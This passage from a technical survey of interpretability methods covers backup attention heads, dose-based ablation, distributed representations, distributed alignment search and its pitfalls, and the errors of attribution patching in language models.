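Evidence from other circuits is more limited because nobody has a list of their backups. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by the search. In every model, this harmed the ability to continue repeated text more than when the ten additional heads were random. Averaged over model families, the damage was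 6.7 times that of random heads, but AtP* achieved 6.9 times without first removing a primary set. A single model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised both averages considerably, with each method scoring about 22 on it.

### Do backups switch on, or does opposition fade?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that components take over when others fail. They argue that apparent backups already respond to the signal in the intact model, usually by opposing it in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

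They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set the core to a series of strengths, or doses, instead of simply removing it. A dose of 1 is the core's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between the two.

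For example, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. A dose of 0 is then the midpoint, an activation of 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, because an activation of 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as an activation of 2. So zeroing the neuron would push the model towards "false" more strongly than the false statement does.

Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later components contributed to the right verdict at each dose. A component that switches on when the core fails should show a flat response and then a rise. A component that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

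contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. Of these, it was negative for 52, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass on the core's signal.

Averaged over true and false statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a fitted contribution of about −0.94 at the normal dose, −0.22 at a dose of 0 and +0.51 at −1. If a researcher neutralised the core by setting the dose to 0, this neuron would appear to repair 0.72 of the loss, but its contribution would still favour the wrong verdict, only less strongly than before.

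The straight line is an approximation. A line fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A simple curve through the same three points predicted those results better. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statements, which would change gradually even if each prompt switched abruptly at its own threshold, so they can't rule out switches on individual prompts.

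The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. To test the idea on components they hadn't chosen, they varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together in the IOI task. Seven of the ten heads they tested in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. Two others barely responded. The last, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when they varied 10.7 along with the name movers.

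Even with a negative slope, a component always helps the right answer if "own" is large enough, though it helps less when the signal is strong. Gong and colleagues found that the eight IOI backups together add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 once the name movers are removed. The name movers seem to reduce a helpful contribution from the group as a whole, whereas head 10.7 better fits the description of fading opposition.

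Other experiments support the finding that backups, on average, respond gradually rather than switching on all at once. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%, which is nearly linear. McGrath and colleagues also describe the compensation in Chinchilla as approximately linear.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that such responses may occur because several components can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that makes later ones do less. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. But they saw no sign that models repair the loss of previous-token or induction heads,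 so this explanation can't apply to every component.

The weights of the IOI heads are consistent with this explanation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the name movers write with the directions that later heads read. The match with a head's query weights predicted how strongly the head responded, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across ten heads, but matches with the key and value weights did not. Since queries determine where a head attends, the name movers may be changing where later heads attend.

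### Testing the IOI backups against the name movers

If the eight IOI backups stand in for the name movers, each should matter more when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising heads with and without the name movers, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. The table lists their results next to the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues. A positive change means a head helps more, or harms less, without the name movers.

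| Head | Label | Change in noising effect without the name movers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 (from −1.25 to 0.27) | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | +0.60 (from −0.36 to 0.24) | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012, not reliable |
| 11.9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | At most 0.02 either way | −0.018 |
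| 10.1 | Backup | At most 0.02 either way | −0.004, not reliable |
| 9.0 | Backup | At most 0.02 either way | Not reachable |

Three of the four backups that behave most like name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) barely interact with the name movers. Part of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues chose backups for having a large enough direct effect after the knockout, so a head could qualify even if its effect hadn't grown. Head 9.0 couldn't have changed its output in response to the knockout, because two of the name movers are in its own layer, where heads run in parallel, and the third is in the next layer. The three backups look more like minor name movers that are always active.

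All three did have a negative interaction with their bypass, which the previous section called backup compensation. Something in the rest of the model reduces their effect on clean prompts, but the name movers aren't the main cause. Only a test against a particular group can show whether that group is responsible.

The same three heads respond most in both sets of experiments, although one set removed three name movers and the other varied two. The strongest response comes from head 10.7, which nobody had listed as a backup. Earlier work cited by Ahmad and colleagues found that this head suppresses whatever word the model is already predicting. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress.

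The direct effects reported by Gong and colleagues also show that the eight backups account for only part of the recovery. When the name movers are removed, the backups' total contribution rises by 1.11, while that of all the other remaining heads rises by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. An explanation of how GPT-2 small keeps working without the name movers therefore has to include both heads that stop doing harm and heads that start to help.

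So the list of eight is an imperfect standard for judging a search method. Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing any name movers, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found five heads, three from the original list plus 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time. Head 11.6 was also among the seven that followed the straight line in the dose experiments, so three kinds of evidence suggest that it is a backup missing from the original list.

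### Comparing results from different ablations

The studies differ in what they remove, what they put in its place and what they measure.

| Study | What it removes | Replacement | Measure of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three name movers | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Logit difference |
| McGrath and colleagues | One layer | Output on other factual prompts | Logit of the model's preferred word |
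| Rushing and Nanda | One head | Output on unrelated text | Logit of the actual next token |
| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers | Zero | All logits for the ranking, logit difference for other tests |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Three name movers | Output on a matched prompt with three unrelated names | Logit difference |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Nothing (varies two name movers) | A chosen dose between two matched prompts | Logit difference |

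The amounts of repair in these studies are therefore not comparable. For instance, the 70% in Chinchilla was measured on whole layers recalling facts, while the 30% for normalisation was measured on single heads on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false experiments to normalisation. This is compatible with the 30% because the two figures are shares of different quantities, and because swapping an activation for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing it usually does.

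The value used to replace a head's output affects the result. Rushing and Nanda tested how often removing one head in the small model Pythia-160M reduced the number the model divides by when it normalises. This happened on 91% of tokens when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. For another head with no layers after it, zeroing a helpful output sometimes raised the right token's logit. They recommend either avoiding zero as a replacement value or holding the normalisation fixed.

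Mean ablation isn't a uniform intervention either. Ahmad and colleagues calculated its dose for each pair of IOI prompts. The median was close to 0 for both name movers, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs for 9.6, compared with 8% for 9.9. So two researchers who both report "mean ablation" may have disturbed their models by very different amounts.

These choices seem to affect the rankings of components less than the measured amounts of compensation. Conditional co-ablation scored between 0.961 and 0.974 with three replacement values other than zero. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation didn't create the result. Researchers who report how much a backup compensates should still repeat the measurement with a second replacement value and with fixed normalisation.

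### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation can only find backups for components that the researcher has already identified, but this primary set needn't be complete. The search still scored 0.94 with a single name mover and 0.97 with two. Including the wrong heads does more harm than leaving out some of the right ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. When Gong and colleagues used the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers, the score was 0.69, and with the induction heads it was 0.36. These heads have other roles, so there is no reason to expect that removing them would reveal the same backups.

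The search returns a ranking even for a badly chosen primary set, so the ranking is worth comparing with those for random sets that do similar damage when disabled. It also helps to check whether the top-ranked heads respond more as the primary set grows weaker.

Denoising is a good way to choose the first primary set because it can find components whose loss a backup would hide, as it did with the three name movers. After finding some backups, a researcher can add them to the primary set and search again for components that act only when both groups are removed. Each further round needs about half as many runs as the first because the researcher can reuse the measurements from the intact model. A researcher with no plausible primary set needs a method that searches over combinations directly.

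## How to find information split across components

A backup component can do its job by itself, but a network can also divide one piece of information among several components, so that none of them holds it alone. Probes and single patches can both miss this information, though not always in the same cases.

| Form of storage | Probe on one component | Linear probe on all components | Patching one component |
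|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits whose XOR is the answer | Fails | Fails | Changes the answer if the bit differs |
| Four shares, any two of which give the answer | Fails | Fails | No effect |
| A direction across many neurons | Barely beats chance | Succeeds | Tiny effect |

### Two random bits

Let the secret be a bit s, and let r be a fair coin flip independent of s. The network stores A = r and B = s XOR r, and it outputs A XOR B, which equals s.

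| Secret | Possible values of (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

Neither bit alone carries any information about the secret, so a probe on either one is right half the time. Logistic regression on both bits also fails, because neither bit is correlated with the secret and so each gets a weight of zero. A probe that can multiply the two bits together succeeds.

A network normally has no source of randomness, so r has to come from some detail of the prompt that is unrelated to the secret. If a researcher can identify that detail and hold it fixed, an ordinary probe can read s from B. For example, B equals s in prompts where r is 0.

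Patching works better than probing here because flipping either bit flips the output. But average effects can mislead, as with any XOR. If the counterfactual prompt has the opposite secret and a fresh coin flip, exactly one of the two bits differs between the prompts. Averaged over many pairs of prompts, noising either bit alone has an effect of 0.5 and noising both has an effect of 1, which wrongly suggests that each component supplies half of the answer.

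The split is visible in individual pairs, because each bit's effect on a pair is always 0 or 1, never one half. It is also visible with the counterfactual suggested earlier for XORs, which changes both bits but keeps the answer the same.

### Shares that correct errors

A threshold code can defeat single patches as well. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic scheme in 1979 as a way to divide a secret among several people. This small version uses the five values 0 to 4 and arithmetic modulo 5, where 4 + 1 = 0. To store a secret s, choose a random r and compute four shares:

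share i = s + r × i (mod 5), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

With s = 3 and r = 2, the shares are 0, 2, 4 and 1. They lie on a line with slope r, and the secret is the line's height at i = 0.

One share reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is consistent with it for exactly one value of r. Two shares determine the line, and therefore the secret. With all four, a decoder can recover the secret even if one share is wrong, by finding the line that passes through at least three shares. The true line passes through the three correct shares. Any other line meets the true line in at most one point, so it passes through at most one correct share and the wrong one.

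A counterfactual prompt with s = 1 and r = 2 has shares 3, 0, 2 and 4, all of which differ from the clean ones.

| Number of shares patched | Line through at least three shares | Output | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | None | Undetermined | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | Counterfactual | 1 | 1 |

The table counts an undetermined output as halfway between the two answers. Denoising gives the same numbers, so every single-component score is zero in both directions. This was also true of the three-way majority vote, but each input to a majority vote agrees with the output 75% of the time when the inputs are fair coins, so a probe on one input would do better than chance. Here a probe on one share does no better than guessing among five values. The dependence first appears in pairs, and each pair has an interaction of 0.5.

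Larger codes can also hide information from tests on pairs of components. If any k of n shares determine the secret and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it, the code can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong shares, rounded down. With n = 7 and k = 3, it can correct two wrong shares, so patching any two has no effect.

Ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce such an exact code, but the example shows that a set of null results can prove little. It is also another reason to patch large units before small ones. If the large patch changes the answer and none of the small ones do, the researcher knows that the information is in the large unit and can test successively smaller groups within it.

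### A direction across many neurons

In a more ordinary case, there is no code, and each component carries only weak evidence about a variable. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and one value of a variable raises every neuron's activation by 0.3 while the other value lowers it by 0.3. Each activation also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. If this other variation is normally distributed and independent between neurons, guessing the variable's value from one neuron succeeds 62% of the time, and guessing from the sum of all 100 succeeds 99.9% of the time.

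If 100 neurons carry equal shares of a signal and later layers use their sum, patching one neuron moves the signal by only 1% of the distance between its two values. The neurons don't interact, since their small effects add up to the whole effect. But a search that discards weak components would discard all 100.

The remedy is to patch the direction instead of the neurons. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction, h the activations in the run being patched, and h′ the activations on the other input. The patched activations are

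h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

This moves h to the same position along v as h′ and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. In the example, every entry of v is 0.1, and one patch transfers the whole signal.

### Two trained networks

Some neural networks have to recombine a secret that a chip has split. Laboratories that certify chip security try to extract a chip's secret keys from physical measurements, such as power consumption. Chip designers defend against this with masking. For a secret value x, the chip draws a random mask m and works with two shares, m and x XOR m, neither of which is related to x on its own. A network trained to predict x from the measurements must find traces of both shares and combine them, usually without being given the value of either share.

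Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, studied how such networks do it. In one public dataset, the measurements mainly reflected how many of the eight bits in each share were 1. The network's performance twice stayed flat and then improved suddenly. After these jumps, its first-layer activations formed a grid when plotted along two principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), with each axis corresponding to one share.

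They tested this by fixing one of the two directions at a value corresponding to a share of all 0s or all 1s. XOR with 0s changes nothing, so the output should then depend only on the other share. It did, which let them estimate the hidden shares without being given any masks. They checked the estimates against the measurements and found matching activity at sensible points, with the mask appearing early, when the chip loads it. On a second dataset with a more complicated masking scheme, patching again affected the outputs, but not cleanly enough to recover the masks accurately.

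The second network comes from a puzzle published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. The network labels short texts for eight features, such as whether they mention food or a country, and solvers had to find the feature that its second hidden layer does not store linearly. Fitting a linear probe for each feature was enough to identify it. Seven features scored above 0.97, and "country" scored 0.43, no better than chance. A nonlinear probe for "country" scored 0.96, so the layer did contain the information.

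The layer uses one direction for both food and country. A text's coordinate along this direction is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't, and it is closer to zero if the text mentions a country. Mentioning a country therefore lowers the coordinate for texts that mention food and raises it for all others, and the two effects cancel in a linear probe. Reversing the sign for texts without food raised the linear probe's score to 0.93. Food has the same role as the coin flip r above, since the country feature is easy to read once food is known. Patching the coordinate changed the network's output, which shows that later layers use it.

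### Distributed alignment search

In both of these networks, researchers found the important directions by examining the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns them from the effects of patching. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS starts with a guess about the algorithm a network uses.

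1. Write down the algorithm, including the intermediate variable of interest. For the IOI task, this could be whether the repeated name comes first or second.
2. Choose a place in the network, and the number of dimensions, k, that might hold the variable.
3. Take two inputs, an original and a donor. Run the algorithm on the original with the variable set to its value on the donor, and record the answer as the target.
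4. Run the network on both inputs, and multiply the activations at the chosen place by a rotation matrix. This describes the same activations in new coordinates, each of which can mix many neurons.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the original with those of the donor, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the target, without changing the network's own weights.
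7. Repeat for many pairs, then test the rotation on new ones.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the target answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a tiny network that computes p AND q. Its two hidden units are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. On the input (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Setting p to 1 on the first input should make the output true, but patching in the first unit's value from (1, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. Rotating the units by −20 degrees recovers p and q. Patching the first of these rotated coordinates and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the output becomes true.

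They also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first computes two variables, one for whether each pair matches. For these variables, the best rotation of the first layer scored 1.00, the neurons closest to the learned directions scored 0.73, and the best set of whole neurons found by direct search scored 0.60. Chance was about 0.50. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they are stronger evidence that an alignment exists than of how well it generalises.

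A perfect score doesn't show how the network stores the variable. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word implies the second". But a further rotation split that subspace into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with a score of about 0.97. The network was storing the two words together and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same test on the network that compared pairs scored about 0.51, so that network did store whether the objects matched.

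In the XOR example, DAS with k = 2 could likewise swap both bits at once and transfer the secret perfectly, although no single direction stores it. The choice of k therefore matters. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns how many dimensions to swap by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

### The subspace illusion

DAS looks for any direction that produces the target answer when patched, and such a direction need not be one the network normally uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example with three hidden units. On input x the units are x, 0 and x, and the output is

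0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it would affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, using a donor input of 5 on an original input of 1. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. Instead, it uses the variation in the disconnected unit to make the dormant unit nonzero.

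This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the output. To check whether a direction depends on these dimensions, one can remove the part of it that lies in them and patch along what remains. Patching the whole component is another check.

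Makelov, Lange and Nanda used DAS to look for information about name position in the IOI task at two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that a patch removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
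| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect in both checks, while the residual-stream direction passes them. The residual-stream direction is also close to the direction that most changes where the name movers attend (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Directions in the residual stream are generally safer because everything earlier components have written at that position must pass through the stream. In the MLP, by contrast, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

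The illusion may also partly explain why ROME can rewrite a fact in almost any layer, as Hase and colleagues found, whether or not causal tracing identifies that layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that such an edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention stops working when its disconnected part is removed. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that never stored the fact.

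### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. Their example is the third unit in the network above, which obviously carries the signal. Patching along this unit's full direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the faithful direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

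This calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula assumes a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remaining vector to that length restores the full effect, so the third unit passes after all, but so does the misleading direction. The network has only one output, so both directions have the same remainder, which points along (0, 2, 1). The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence, because the two directions behave differently in that model and patching the whole component gives an independent check.

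Wu and colleagues also object that finding a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves the task over 90% of the time, amounts to finding nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had argued that 46.7% of the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three such components would reverse the answer. However, the percentage can be large even when the logit difference is tiny. For example, if a patch lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the logit difference but doesn't change the answer.

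Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda is strongest on factual recall. Makelov, Lange and Nanda learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, so DAS could succeed by finding any direction that makes the model return the donor's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

Both sides agree that the layer-8 MLP carries almost no information about name position in normal runs of the IOI task. They disagree about what to call a direction that affects the output only when patched. Either way, the checks are worth running for a researcher who wants to know what a model normally does.

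The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry to directions that models do use. Its hypothetical example is a language model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Patching along a mixture of the two can make it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb. Suppose "man" and "woman" are −2 and +2 on the gender direction, and singular and plural are −1 and +1 on the number direction. Patching "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between them adds 2 to both coordinates. The number coordinate goes from −1 to +1, so the model continues with "are".

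The direction in the earlier illusion was dormant on ordinary inputs, whereas the number direction here is always active. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A useful control is to run DAS with an algorithm that the network certainly doesn't use. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for either.

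### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The BlueDot network stores "country" in a way that no linear probe can read, so it may seem natural to replace the rotation in DAS with a nonlinear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the method uninformative unless something limits the map. If the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm, under five conditions:

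- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the input, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and set the activations so that the network gives the same answer. The map then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network itself computes.

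The experiments dropped the last condition. With a nonlinear map, DAS scored 100% on the IOI task in language models with random weights. The algorithm also fitted two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. In the network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps scored worse in later layers, which suggests where the network uses each variable. This pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps.

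Rotations have a milder version of this problem. When Geiger and colleagues applied ordinary DAS to untrained networks, it scored no better than chance if the hidden layer was small, but its score rose when the layer was far larger than the input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a good baseline for any DAS result.

Testing the map on new data also helps, as long as the new data differ from the training data in the details that a map could memorise. Sutter and colleagues found that the nonlinear map scored poorly when the training and test names were different, but did well on unseen sentences when the names overlapped. They offer no general rule for how much flexibility to allow. They suggest linear maps when there is reason to think that the information is stored linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

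### Decodable but unused information

Looking for distributed information also increases the risk of the opposite mistake, which is to find information that the network never uses. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on a task with a known formula. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model reports one digit of N written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

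where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 255 in base 16, for example, the digit at position 1 is 15. The models were right 99.83% of the time on new combinations of N and B.

The formula suggests that a model would compute B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes supported this. At the token that gives D, they recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient N / B^D. A linear formula based on N, B and D explained only 50%, so the quotient was much easier to read from the activations than from the inputs.

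To test whether the answer depends on that quotient, Darade and Thorat patched only what the output positions read from the D token, using donors that differed from the original in one number.

| Number that differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions had been reading the quotient, changing N or B would also have changed the answer, so they were evidently reading only D. A search for the important connections found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that meet at the output positions. The models might still follow the formula after that point, but the experiments did not examine this.

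Probes could recover the intermediate quantities fairly well even from untrained copies of the models, presumably because random layers also mix their inputs in many ways. Any probe result is therefore worth checking by repeating the probe on an untrained network and then patching the route the information would have to take.

### How distributed real models are

Wu and colleagues used DAS to find where GPT-2 small stores name position in the IOI task. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 scored about 70%, and one in the output of that layer's attention heads scored about 48%. But directions trained on each of the 12 heads separately all scored 0%. Even together, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, scored below 20%. In layer 9, the strongest name mover also scored 0% by itself, and it took up to 11 heads to reach the full score. They conclude that attention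 heads process this information in a very distributed way.

The scores probably exaggerate how distributed the information is. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only answers that flip, so a head that moves the logit difference almost halfway to the other name still scores zero. Several heads that each add a moderate push to the residual stream would produce the same pattern without any code or synergy. Individual heads do stand out on other measures. Head 8.6 has the largest noising effect of any head, and when Wu and colleagues left out one layer-8 head at a time, the score fell most without 8.6 or 8.10. The information also wasn't spread across the text, since a direction trained on 16 earlier token positions together scored only 3%.

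Two results from late 2026 challenge the common view that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, 2026) estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) finds that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

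If this holds widely, the effect of patching a neuron should be easier to interpret than many researchers have assumed. But a neuron with only one function may share it with many others. Even if all 100 neurons in the earlier example represented only that variable, patching any one of them would move the signal by just 1%.

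## How to search large models without testing every combination

GPT-2 small has so few attention heads that patching each one in both directions takes under 300 runs per pair of prompts. Larger models have far more components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs, and testing every pair would take more than 10^18.

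Every practical method therefore involves a trade-off. The methods that need the least compute estimate what each component does alone. Others prune the network step by step or learn which sets of components matter.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the patched runs with a gradient. The gradient shows how fast the output measure would change if an activation changed slightly, and one backward pass computes it for all activations.

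Let a be a component's activation in the clean run, δ the counterfactual activation minus the clean one, and M(a) the logit difference as a function of this activation. Patching the component changes M by

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, both at the clean activation. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ. With its sign reversed, this estimates the noising effect before normalisation. Taking the gradient in the counterfactual run gives an estimate of the denoising effect instead. In either direction, the scores for all components cost two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

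The main error is usually the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ. If δ halves, the estimate halves but this term falls to a quarter, so attribution patching works best when the two activations are similar.

Gradient estimates can have large errors for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. On the clean prompt, the first token's attention score is 6 points higher than the second's, and on the counterfactual prompt the scores are equal. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives the first token a weight of 0.998 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual one, a change of −0.498. But at 0.998 the weight has almost levelled off, with a slope of only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, about 34 times too small.

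### AtP* and the search for missed components

Kramár and colleagues studied Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, as in the example. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for what comes after. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs.

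The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the measure by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 25%, the two parts cancel and the estimate is 0. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for every layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.0 visible. The method helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

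Attribution patching with both remedies is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues use it to rank components and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This exposes any overestimates, but a component with an estimate near zero is never tested exactly.

To check whether the ranking missed any components with large effects, researchers also patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest missed effect. The test assumes that the effects within a subset roughly add up, so interactions between components can make the limit wrong.

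### Errors from later layers

The attention remedy corrects the first nonlinear step after the patched activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error comes from later steps. In three families of models, they found that the curvature of the model's output as a function of a neuron was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. This doesn't contradict the results for AtP*, because its attention remedy applies to queries and keys rather than neurons, and Zhang and Wang did not compare the two methods directly.

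They propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g·δ|)

In the attention example, the second-order term is −0.044 and the estimate is −0.015, so R is about 3, which is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable. On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

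Adding the second-order term to the estimate gives −0.059 in the example, which is still far from −0.498 because the curvature changes over the course of the patch. Splitting the patch into five equal steps, and using the slope and curvature at the start of each, gives −0.488. Zhang and Wang tested both the one-step and five-step versions. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

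| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on some tasks but hardly at all on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, the activations differed so much between prompts that a single step overshot and doubled the error.

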